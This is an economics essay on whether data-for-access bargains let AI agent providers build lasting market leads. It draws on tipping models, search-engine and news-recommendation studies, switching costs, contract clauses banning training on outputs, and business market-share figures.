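For the lead to grow, the quality gap has to win customers, who then bring more data. Take two providers and let x be the leader's market share above one half, so that a 60% share means x = 0.10. The difference between the two shares is 2x. Suppose each unit of that difference creates a quality gap of β, and each unit of quality gap wins the leader γ of share above one half. Then:

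next period's x = 2βγ × this period's x

One provider ends up with nearly all of the market only if 2βγ is greater than 1. If 2βγ is less than 1, the lead shrinks each period and the providers move back towards equal shares.

If β is 10 points of error, a provider with 60% of the market has an agent 2 points better than its rival's. If each point of advantage wins 3% of the market, γ is 0.03 and 2βγ is 0.6; at 7% per point, 2βγ is 1.4.

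| Period | Leader's share when 2βγ = 0.6 | Leader's share when 2βγ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 56% | 64% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 69.6% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 51.3% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 100% |

The learning curve determines β. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, β is about 10 when the two providers together collect 200 records per period, and about 1 when they collect 20,000. At the larger volume, the market with the more responsive customers has a product of 0.14 instead of 1.4, and a lead that would have taken the whole market at the smaller volume nearly disappears in two periods. So a market can tip while it is young and even out once it is mature, provided the rival is still there. A rival with no customers collects no records, so it would have to buy or simulate them to return.

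These calculations use only the latest period's records. If old data keep a fraction r of their value from one period to the next, the multiplier becomes r + 2βγ. With r = 0.5 and 2βγ = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.1, so the lead grows instead of shrinking.

That result holds only if β stays the same, and old data tend to reduce β because they move both providers to the part of the curve where extra records matter less. In the example, keeping half the value of old data doubles each provider's effective stock and cuts β from 10 to about 3.5. The multipliers for the two markets in the table then become 0.71 and 0.99, so the lead that was fading fades more slowly and the lead that was growing stops growing. Durable data therefore make a lead last longer but do not always make it self-reinforcing.

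### Paying for customers in order to learn from them

Providers can also use prices to influence the loop. In the model by Hagiu and Wright, an incumbent and an entrant compete in every period, and each product improves with use until it reaches a ceiling. Either firm may sell below cost to win customers whose data will improve its product later. Free tokens and discounts look much like such subsidies.

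The firm with the most data at the start does not always win. Suppose the incumbent's agent can't improve any further and is worth 10 a period to each customer. The entrant's agent is worth only 2 now, but if the entrant wins the customers, it will be worth 6 in the next period, 10 in the one after and 14 from then on. If everyone values next period at 90% of this one, the entrant's agent is worth a discounted average of 11.8 a period, compared with the incumbent's 10, so the entrant can afford to undercut the incumbent until its agent catches up. If everyone values next period at only half of this one, the average falls to 5.5 and the incumbent keeps the market.

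In this model, the firm with the better overall offer wins every customer, but competition from the loser limits what it can charge. A provider whose agent is half a point better might therefore hold the whole market and still earn very little extra from it.

Customers get only as much value as the losing firm would have offered them, so a strong second provider benefits even the firms that never buy from it. An insurer that gives its files only to the leader weakens the competitor that keeps the leader's price down. As with the 100 rival firms, no single insurer has a reason to consider this, and all the insurers can end up paying more.

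The winning provider earns more by learning across customers than by learning from each one separately. When an agent adapts to one insurer's procedures, the insurer can foresee that leaving will become expensive, so it demands a better price at the start. When the agent learns from all insurers together, an insurer's choice doesn't affect its own later options, so it has no reason to ask for that discount. A provider should therefore value the right to train its general model more than the right to fine-tune a private one.

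Business agents will often combine the two kinds of learning, and Hagiu and Wright show that customers then care about each other's choices. An insurer that expects to stay with its adapted agent wants to use the provider that other insurers will choose, because their files will keep improving the general model. If everyone expects the others to choose the best-known provider, everyone may choose it, even when another has the better product and both are free. This can happen even if neither provider starts with any data. Announcing a large data deal could therefore attract customers before the data have improved anything.

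### Whether a tipped market stays tipped

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much stronger conclusion. In their model, two firms take turns investing in quality, and a firm that had more customers in the last period can improve its product more cheaply. With the letters changed to avoid confusion, the cost of raising quality by q is:

cost = g × q²/2 + s × q × (1 − D)

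Suppose a firm's cost of improving its product by an amount q is gq²/2 + s(1 − D)q, where D is the firm's previous market share, g reflects how hard the product is to improve, and s reflects how much user data help. If g = 1, s = 0.4 and q = 0.5, a firm with 80% of the market pays 0.165 for the improvement, and a firm with 20% pays 0.285, over 70% more. The larger firm therefore improves faster and gains market share, which lowers its costs again.

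If the firms compete for long enough, almost any initial difference in quality tips the market toward one of them. The loser stops investing because it knows the leader can match any improvement for less. The leader also invests less, since it no longer has a rival to beat. Its data now serve mainly to keep other firms out, and even a firm with somewhat better technology may decide not to enter.

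This differs from the simple loop, in which some markets even out, because Prüfer and Schottmüller set no upper limit on quality, so data keep making improvements cheaper however good the product already is. They acknowledge that a limit would let the smaller firm catch up, and they leave older data out of the model for simplicity.

For agents, whether a provider keeps its advantage therefore depends largely on whether performance on the task has a ceiling. An agent that handles every standard refund correctly can't do better, but running a whole claims department may have no ceiling that any provider will reach soon. A provider could lose its advantage in refunds and keep it in more ambitious work, as long as the records it collects still help there.

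### Entering the next industry

Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected when user data from one make it cheaper to improve a product in the other. A firm that dominates the first can enter the second with an advantage and may repeat the move in a third, which they call a domino effect. The data can help in both directions. For example, a provider with an accounting agent might enter insurance at a loss because insurance records would also improve that agent.

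The strength of this effect depends on how well skills transfer between industries. Suppose a record from another industry improves a claims agent a tenth as much as a real claims file does. A provider with 10,000 records from each of ten other industries would then match a specialist with 10,000 claims files before signing its first insurer. On the example curve, both would have an avoidable error of 1%. If records from other industries help only a hundredth as much, the provider would start with the equivalent of 1,000 claims files and an avoidable error of 3.2%.

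A model would probably learn some of the same things from each industry's records, so the tenth industry would add less than the first. Collecting records from many industries is most useful for entering new fields and beating small specialists, and less useful against a specialist that already has plenty of its own records.

The second market a firm enters can also be its customers' own. Prüfer and Schottmüller model a data-driven firm entering a traditional industry, as online map providers did with paper maps. If the firm can afford to enter and immediately gains customers, the market eventually tips in its favour, even if the established product was better at first. An insurer that trains a provider's agent might therefore help create a competitor as well as a supplier. But insurers need licences and capital, and the model predicts entry only where such costs are not prohibitive.

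### How a smaller provider can overtake

*Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) models an industry in which data are a by-product of production. Data help a firm choose better methods, so it becomes more productive, grows and generates more data. Firms also produce more than they otherwise would to learn from the extra data. Each additional piece of data improves a firm's forecasts by less than the one before, but in a numerical example the benefits of size outweigh this, and the largest firms become much larger.

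However, some firms in the model get more data from each unit of output. A small one loses money at first because it doesn't yet know what customers want, but it later overtakes larger firms if it can finance the losses. Thrive's accountants, for example, correct OpenAI's models as they work. A startup that records every correction on 1,000 tax returns might learn more than a rival with 10,000 finished returns and no corrections. Farboodi and colleagues find that overtaking takes longer when old data remain useful and less time when conditions change quickly. They chose round numbers for most of their settings, so their example shows that these effects can occur, not how large they are.

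A better method can also make up for fewer records. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, separates the number of observations, n, from S, the share of the variation in outcomes that the firm's technology could explain with unlimited data. The share that it does explain is approximately:

S / (1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

With S = 0.5, a firm explains 45% of the variation from 10 observations and 49% from 40, and it can never pass 50%. A rival with a better method (S = 0.6) explains 56% from 10 observations, so the first firm cannot catch up by collecting more data.

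When both data and technology are scarce, each makes the other more valuable, so an early leader in data also gains more from technical advances. Once either is abundant, it can substitute for the other. Colla Rizzi gives the example of Google Translate, which needed less specialised data after it adopted neural networks that carry knowledge between languages. His model covers statistical prediction, which is much simpler than an agent running a claims office, but it suggests that data are a stronger barrier in fields where agents barely work than in fields where they already work well.

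Hagiu and Wright find a similar pattern in learning curves that start flat, then rise, then level off. If neither firm has enough data to get off the flat part, a technical advance that brings both closer to the rising part helps the firm that is ahead. If both are on the rising part, an advance that brings them closer to the point where the curve levels off helps the firm that is behind.

### The same data in many hands

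Data are non-rival, meaning many providers can train on the same data, so a provider's lead often exists because contracts keep the data from its competitors. Suppose five providers each have 10,000 different claims files, which gives each an avoidable error of 1% on the example curve. If all five can train on all 50,000 files, their avoidable error falls to about 0.45% and none of them has a lead. If only one provider gets all the files, its customers get an equally good agent, but no competitor can match it.

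Jones and Tonetti's model includes this pull towards a single owner, because its firms would like to merge into one economy-wide company that could use everybody's data. In their numerical example, which allows for people's privacy, welfare is highest when each firm shares 56% of its data with others. Firms that own their data share only 13%, which leaves welfare at about 93% of the best possible level. These figures are illustrative, but they show that keeping data apart lowers welfare. A dominant provider can cite this loss in its favour, although wide licensing would also avoid it.

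Prüfer and Schottmüller find that if competitors share user data, the market no longer tends to tip toward one firm, because a larger market share no longer makes it cheaper to improve a product. The effect on overall welfare is uncertain, partly because two firms then pay for similar research. Hagiu and Wright add that an entrant expecting to receive the leader's data may stop offering low prices to attract customers and gain data of its own. In their model, sharing is most likely to help customers when the firm receiving the data is far behind.

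### When a bargain would entrench a provider

For a data-for-access bargain to start a lead that grows, several things have to be true at the same time:

- The records still improve the agent noticeably at the work that customers want. Another thousand routine login faults would probably do little for a coding agent, while a thousand unusual injury claims might do a lot for a claims agent.
- The improvement reaches other customers, which it cannot do if the provider may only fine-tune a private model.
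- The provider gets a meaningful amount of data that it would not otherwise have. One firm's test prompts add little to the traffic that a large provider already receives with customers' permission. Expert corrections from dozens of accounting firms are a more substantial addition.
- Customers respond strongly enough to quality for 2βγ to exceed 1. If most of them choose an agent on price, or because it comes with their office software, better data will win few of them.

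A lead that has started to grow will last only under further conditions:

- Rivals cannot get a good substitute. They might license the same records, buy similar ones, build synthetic tasks, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Most of the current bargains are not exclusive, which helps them.
- Old records remain useful, or the leader keeps collecting new ones faster than its rivals.
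- No rival has both a better way of learning and enough money to survive its early losses. This condition is more likely to hold against a startup with good ideas than against another of the largest AI companies.

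## What studies find about data and market position

Researchers have measured the link between data and market position mostly in web search. A search engine records what people typed and which result they clicked, so nearly every search gives it some evidence of whether its results were useful. Google has about 90% of the global search market, and its critics have long attributed part of that lead to data. Studies of online retail and news recommendation add evidence on whether old records, new records or more customers help most.

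### How quickly the gains shrink

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used Microsoft's internal logs to measure how its search engine, Bing, learns. They sampled 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year and followed each for the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

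Comparing early searches with later ones would be misleading because the people searching change. The first people to search for a breaking story want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and never click. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result at the top. This assumes that more search data can affect clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

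If n is the number of earlier searches for a term, their fitted curve is:

click-through rate = constant + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

The relationship is close to logarithmic, so each doubling of searches adds roughly the same amount. Going from 10 searches to 20 adds about 0.45 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.58 but takes a hundred times as many new searches.

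On the earlier example learning curve for agents, a provider with four times its rival's data lost most of its advantage as both grew. On Bing's curve, the same fourfold lead gives a small advantage that lasts. An engine with 400 searches for a term is about 1.0 points ahead of one with 100, and an engine with 10,000 is about 1.2 points ahead of one with 2,500.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it rests on strong assumptions and uses a curve fitted to new search terms to predict results for popular ones. But earlier studies of other search logs found gains of similar size. In one, going from 300 searches to 1,900 added about 2 points, compared with 1.5 on the Bing curve.

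A much smaller engine had more to gain from additional data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a privacy-focused search engine in Munich, for *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from all its records of past clicks down to 0.1% of them, without changing its algorithm. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for 493 of the queries, without knowing which engine had produced them.

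Klein and colleagues sorted the queries into five groups by popularity.

| Group | Share of different queries | Average searches a week | Share of traffic | Did results still improve with Cliqz's last data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most popular) | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | No |
| 2 | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | No |
| 3 | 4% | 3.2 | 10% | No |
| 4 | 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes |
| 5 (rarest) | 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes |

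For the three groups of popular searches, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. For the two groups of rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. A new engine could therefore match Google on popular searches but return worse results for most of its traffic.

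The way Cliqz removed data probably exaggerates this result. It multiplied each click count by the share of data it was keeping and rounded down. A result with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a result with one click lost it at every level below 100%. A real engine with half as much data would still have about half of those single clicks. Other choices had the opposite effect. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and cutting every count by the same proportion left the data less noisy than a truly small dataset.

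The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google with access to Google's data, because the experiment only tested the effect of removing data. Cliqz announced shortly afterwards that it was closing.

The Bing and Cliqz results are consistent if the value of a rival's data depends on how many times a company would have to double its own data to match the rival's. Bing, the second-largest engine, is only a few doublings behind Google, so Google's data would add little. Cliqz was many doublings behind, so it had more to gain. By the same reasoning, one more firm's support tickets might barely improve a large AI provider's agent but greatly improve a startup's. A large provider that buys such records may therefore gain more from keeping them from a small rival than from training on them.

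### Old records and new ones

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, tested whether search engines need their old records. European regulators had pressed search engines to keep personal data for less time. Yahoo cut its retention limit from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its limit from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. As a sign of search quality, Chiou and Tucker looked at where users went next, because a user who leaves a search engine for another search page has probably not found what they wanted.

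They compared traffic leaving Bing and Yahoo with traffic leaving engines whose policies had not changed, using data on internet users in the United Kingdom. After Bing's change, the average share of visits going on to each search site fell by about 0.05 percentage points compared with the other engines. A fall suggests better results, but this one is tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The six-month estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a rise of about 0.2 points, roughly a quarter of the 0.85% of outgoing clicks that the average site received. The results therefore rule out a collapse in quality but not a moderate decline.

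The policies also removed less data than the term "data retention" suggests. Bing deleted the internet address attached to each old search, which helps to identify the person who made it. The engine could still learn which page most people had clicked after typing a certain phrase. Chiou and Tucker's result is therefore mainly evidence about the value of linking old searches to individuals, and it provides little evidence about the value of the searches themselves. They also acknowledge that their measure may miss finer differences in quality. Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.

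A coding error at a German news site gives more direct evidence on the value of recent data. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment that ran there for more than 20 weeks. On each visit, the site randomly showed readers either the editor's homepage or a version in which an algorithm could choose the fourth article and reorder those below it. For one week, the error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data about individual readers, and readers clicked on its choices less than on the editor's. The loss was smaller for readers with a longer history on the site, so older data reduced it but did not prevent it.

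News goes out of date faster than most office work. An accountant's method for reconciling two ledgers may stay useful for years, while a reader's interest in an election may last a week. For fast-changing work, the news result suggests that a provider with a continuing stream of records has an advantage over one that bought an archive such as Spirit Airlines'. It also suggests that a firm could take away much of its value to the provider by no longer sharing new records, even though the provider keeps the old ones.

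Long histories seem to matter more in forecasting demand. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied Amazon's sales forecasts and separated the effect of observing each product for longer from the effect of observing more products. Statistical theory predicts that forecast errors fall in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods. If T rises from 25 weeks to 100, the second term falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

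The forecasts improved as products built up a longer history, but adding products made almost no difference. Bajari and colleagues caution that longer histories may not explain all of the improvement. For example, products that stay on sale for years may differ from those that disappear.

If business agents work like Amazon's forecasts, most of the learning would be within-customer, and a provider would gain more from ten years of one insurer's claims than from one year of claims from ten insurers. But forecasting sales is a narrow task, and Amazon may learn little about a tent's sales from a new toaster's. Two insurers' claims probably have more in common than those products' sales do.

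### More customers, or more about each one

The news experiment also tested whether readers benefit from each other's data. When the algorithm had little data on a reader and relied on what others were clicking, it did worse than the editor. It increased clicks on the slot it controlled by about 4% across all readers, and by 18.5% for a reader with 50 past visits. The gains from each further visit then diminished quickly.

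Having more readers on the site improved the algorithm, but only for readers whose tastes were close to the average. Claussen and colleagues call this a local data network effect. A provider with many car insurers as customers might therefore become very good at ordinary car claims without improving much for an insurer that covers racehorses. If so, specialist providers could survive next to a large general one.

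The editor also beat the algorithm on days with surprising news, when past clicks were a poor guide. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate that the best mixture of editor and algorithm would increase clicks by up to 13%. Sen told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that data can give a news organisation some strategic advantage but "doesn't seem to be a runaway hit" that brings dominance.

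Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found evidence from Yahoo that a search engine learns faster from many users when it knows more about each of them. For example, if the engine knows that a person searching for "jaguar" has recently looked up car parts, it can learn from that person's click what car enthusiasts want. Without that history, the click shows only that somebody preferred a certain page.

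A 2019 draft of *Data Network Effects* uses about 80 million Yahoo searches from 32 days in 2010, covering some 67,000 search terms. For each term, the paper calculates how often the average person searching for that term had used Yahoo that month. It then compares the click-through rate for the first 100 searches in the period with the rate for the last 100.

Among terms that began with a rate of 25%, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points after 10,000 searches by users with longer histories, and by 4.8 points after 10,000 searches by users with shorter ones. The histories differed only slightly, with the longer ones averaging 4.8 searches a month and the shorter ones 2.8. People who search more often may also look for different things or click differently, so the longer histories may not explain the whole gap. The figures are from an early draft, but the published study reaches the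 same conclusion.

Of these results, this one most supports worries about data-for-access bargains. Most studies find that the gains from more data of one kind diminish, which should help smaller companies catch up. Schäfer and Sapi argue that such studies underestimate the advantage of size if they ignore how the two kinds of data interact. In an office, the equivalent of a user's history would be the rest of the firm's records. A provider that sees the ticket, the Slack discussion and the code change can probably learn more from an engineer's correction than one that sees only the correction. Deals that put engineers inside the firm, such as OpenAI's with Thrive, could provide this context, but a few test prompts could not.

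### Whether better results win customers

Data can entrench a company only if customers notice the better product and choose it. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 people in an online panel, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

One group had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. The other groups' behaviour suggests that many had never given Bing a fair trial, although this result alone could also mean that people know both products and prefer Google.

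The researchers offered most people in another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users offered that amount switched. When they then had to choose without payment, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. The researchers offered a third group $10 to change their default engine for only two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to.

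The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's results for some people to make it worse. Those users noticed and gave it lower ratings, but Bing's market share among them fell by 3.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks had a much larger effect, raising its share among Google users to 31%.

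Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate different policies in the US desktop search market. The table gives Google's share against Bing's, accounting for how user data affects quality.

| Scenario | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current market | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users have to choose an engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
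| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Users are attentive, well informed and can switch freely | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| The same, and Google also shares its data | 75.6% | $5.94 |

Sharing the data has almost no effect, even when users know how good each engine is, because Bing's results improve only slightly and users respond only slightly to better results. In the simulations, the loop from users to data to quality and back to users makes other changes in market share about 1% larger. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a 2βγ of roughly 0.01, far below the tipping point of 1.

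The simulations cover only desktop search, and the participants were richer and better educated than the average American. The simulations also leave out any response by Google and any investment Bing might make if it expected to gain users. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google. When the researchers assumed the strongest user response to search quality that their results allowed, data sharing had a larger but still minor effect.

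Klein and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from the Cliqz experiment that mandatory data sharing is necessary for more competition in search, though probably not sufficient. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the two engines have different problems. Cliqz couldn't keep users while it failed on most of its traffic, so it needed better data before anything else could help. Bing's results are already good enough that its main problem is getting people to try it. A new AI provider may need better data first and then have trouble getting people to try its product.

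### Borrowing the leader's results

A small company can sometimes use what a leader has learned without seeing the leader's data. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) studied a Chinese technology company that was building its own search product. As users typed, its app showed them a mix of its own search suggestions and ones it got through an API from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company cut off the leader's suggestions for some of its more than 2.3 million users in the study, chosen at random.

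Users without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. A 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduced clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so not having the leader's suggestions reduced clicks on the top result by a little under 1%.

Clicks on suggestions were 8% to 9% lower in the first three weeks, but only around 4% lower by the last weeks. Lei and colleagues checked several explanations, including that users had adapted. Their evidence suggests that the company's own data reduced the loss. The loss was smaller for searches on which the company had gathered more records, and the company seems to have gathered useful records faster once it stopped relying on the leader. A shorter experiment would have made the leader's advantage look about twice as large.

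Many software vendors are in a similar position to this company because they build their products on an AI provider's model. Lei and colleagues' result suggests that a vendor which always uses the provider's answers may put off building its own agent, and that if it stopped using them, the harm would shrink after a few months. But replacing a frontier model is much harder than replacing search suggestions. The company in the study had about 100 million monthly users to learn from, so a vendor with 50 customers would recover much more slowly, if at all.

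Lei and colleagues also describe research on companies that gained access to outside data. Chinese facial-recognition firms with access to government surveillance video innovated more. When the United States made satellite maps of the Earth available to everyone, mining companies discovered more gold, and the maps especially helped new entrants compete with established companies. Both cases show that data can matter a great deal to firms that previously had none.

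### What carries over to AI agents

The best-known forecast about data and market power in the AI industry came from a Google engineer's memo, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, which leaked in May 2023. It predicted that freely available models would catch up with those of the largest companies, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

The first half of that forecast proved fairly accurate. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding less than two months after o1's full release. DeepSeek had far fewer users than OpenAI, so a large user base was evidently not essential for reaching that level. DeepSeek may have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's work, since OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek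 had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

The second half did worse, because businesses still pay OpenAI and Anthropic for models they cannot download. A company that catches up with last year's model can still be behind this year's. Mathematics tests also don't measure how well a model handles a firm's claims or tickets, where records of real work are more likely to matter. The R1 episode is therefore strong evidence against a lasting lead in general ability, but weak evidence about the value of operational data.

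Cursor's gains from live use were modest. Its Grok 4.7 beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on legal work, even though Cursor's product is for programmers. This suggests a provider can lead in a field without having many customers there, though Cursor's owner, SpaceX, may have had other data to draw on.

The search studies are probably a better guide to agents doing common tasks than to agents doing rare ones. Cliqz needed little data to answer popular queries well, and an agent should likewise learn to reset passwords from a modest number of examples. Any provider can get those examples, so trading access for data is unlikely to create a lasting lead in common tasks. Unusual claims and obscure software faults seem more like Cliqz's rare queries, where more data kept improving the results.

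An AI agent learns differently from a search engine. Much of the data the search engine Cliqz relied on was counts of clicks on each page for a given query or similar ones. An AI model uses the same parameters for every task, so practice on ordinary claims may also help with unusual ones. If so, rare cases would be less of a barrier than they are in search. Allcott and colleagues found that their results changed little when they allowed Bing to learn about one query from others, but their test covered short search terms, not reasoning that might apply across many kinds of work.

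Other differences make data more important for agents than for search engines. An agent's small errors compound over a long job, while a search user who dislikes the top result can click on the next one.

Business customers are also likely to be more sensitive to quality than Google's users. Search is free, and few people compare two engines. An insurer choosing a claims agent can give two providers the same files and count the mistakes. If the better agent saves it millions of dollars, it has a strong reason to switch, which would make the loop between quality and market share stronger than in search. For the same reason, the insurer is less likely to overlook a good new provider the way most Google users overlooked Bing.

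Providers can also replace agent data, for example with synthetic tasks, more easily than search engines can replace clicks, because a search engine cannot generate a reliable record of what millions of people currently want. If substitutes for agent data work well, an exclusive collection of company records would be worth less than an equally large collection of searches.

The Cliqz experiment could be adapted to settle some of these questions. A provider would train copies of the same agent on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of its customers' records, selecting whole pieces of work at random to avoid Cliqz's rounding problem. It would then test each copy on common tasks and on rare ones, both at firms that had shared their records and at firms that had not. If adding the second half of the records improved the agent only at the firms that supplied them, the provider would have a way to keep its customers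 but little advantage in winning new ones. If it also improved the agent on rare tasks at other firms, the data could help the provider pull ahead of its rivals.

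## What else ties customers to a few providers

A provider can keep its customers without learning anything from their records. An insurer that has built its claims work around one agent may stay because leaving is expensive, even if a rival's agent is just as good. Economists call that expense a switching cost. Switching costs help a provider keep existing customers but, unlike better data, don't help it win new ones.

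Suppose switching providers would cost the insurer $300,000, and it expects to use the agent for three more years. Its current provider can then charge up to $100,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching saves the insurer money. The rival could offer to cover the $300,000, but a small company may not have the money to do that for every customer.

Customers who can't easily leave also have less say over other terms. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Anthropic began storing data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days when it released them, to support its safety work. It did so despite having zero-retention agreements with several business customers. A firm that could move its work within a week would have been better placed to object.

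### The cost of moving an agent

Most of the $300,000 would probably go on rebuilding and testing. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that models behave differently and use different formats. Even software that can connect to several models may need testing and rebuilding when a firm switches models. An instruction that makes one model ask for a missing police report might make another reject the claim. The insurer can find such differences by rerunning its test cases, but if it never wrote any, it will find them while handling real claims.

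The insurer may also have to repeat any fine-tuning, since customers usually use a fine-tuned model through the provider's service and can't take it with them. Repeating the work is fairly quick if the insurer kept its training examples.

Agents also build up a record of how a firm likes things done. Under Cursor's *Privacy Policy*, Grok Bot, SpaceX's agent for office work, keeps conversations until the customer deletes the bot or the account, unless team administrators set a limit of 30 to 365 days. If an adjuster has spent a year correcting an agent in such conversations, a new agent starts without those corrections.

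In coding, competitors have made this tie easier to break. The terminal version of Grok Build, the coding tool that SpaceX formed from Cursor and its own product, can import a developer's settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. It can also continue sessions started in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Developers can often copy settings and session logs as ordinary files. Memory stored on a provider's servers is harder to move unless the provider offers an export.

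Staff and ownership ties, such as OpenAI's with Thrive Holdings, are even harder to undo. Equity also links model companies to cloud providers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025. OpenAI's products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud, although OpenAI can now sell through other clouds.

### Commitments, discounts and bans on training

Some ties are written into the contract. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, which cover the Grok models from SpaceX's AI unit, set a default subscription of one year that renews unless one side gives 30 days' notice. A customer can leave early on 30 days' notice. But unless it leaves because SpaceXSI seriously broke the contract, it forfeits unused credits and still owes any minimum spending it agreed to.

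Volume discounts can keep a customer from moving even part of its work to another provider. For example, if a provider charges $1 per unit of usage and takes 20% off the whole bill for anyone who buys at least 90 units, an insurer that needs 100 units pays $80. If the insurer moves 20 units to a rival, it loses the discount and still pays $80 for the remaining 80. Even a rival with lower prices per unit would have to supply those 20 units free to match the original deal.

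A firm can see these costs when it signs and can renegotiate when the commitment ends, but integration costs build up unnoticed with each project.

Providers also restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs. SpaceXSI gives customers ownership of the outputs but forbids them to "use any Output to train any foundation models" or other AI systems without special permission. OpenAI also bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's terms of service as "similar to xAI's own". SpaceX's AI business was previously called xAI.

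These clauses are aimed at distillation, but SpaceXSI's wording covers much more. An insurer that has used Grok for three years will have thousands of claims letters that Grok drafted and adjusters approved. It owns the letters, but it can't use them to train a small private model to write the same way, even if it never sells that model. A customer that trades its data for access on these terms lets the provider train on its work but doesn't get the same right in return.

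The ban restricts reinforcement learning less. The insurer can still have another model practise on its old claims and score the attempts against decisions that adjusters made themselves, since neither the claims nor the decisions came from Grok. It is less clear whether the ban covers a letter that Grok drafted and an adjuster heavily rewrote.

The clause may constrain rival developers less than customers. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. But an insurer that has a legal department and wants to keep its supplier will probably obey the clause.

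### What market shares suggest about the ties

Shares of the business market for models have changed quickly, which suggests that these ties are not yet strong. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%.

Ramp, which handles company spending, tracks what share of its business customers pay each AI provider. In October 2025, 35.8% paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved ahead in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Anthropic's share had reached 43.8% by August, but it rose only 0.34 points that month, and overall AI adoption was slowing (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).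 The Decoder points out that Ramp's index counts paying firms rather than how much they spend, and that most of those firms are American.

Between October and April, Anthropic gained 20.1 points while OpenAI lost only 3.5. Most of Anthropic's new customers therefore seem to have kept OpenAI or had no subscription to it, so the figures don't show that leaving a provider is easy. A provider can lose its lead while keeping nearly all its customers if the market is growing and new projects can go to competitors.

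Ramp's figures also give a minimum for multi-homing, the use of several competing providers at once. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 46.8% of businesses paid for some AI product, 35.9% paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic shares add up to 55.4%, which is 8.6 points more than the share paying for any AI product, so at least 8.6% of businesses paid both. That is at least 18% of the firms buying AI and 44% of Anthropic's customers. The same calculation for October gives minimums of 12% and 37%. The true figures could be much higher.

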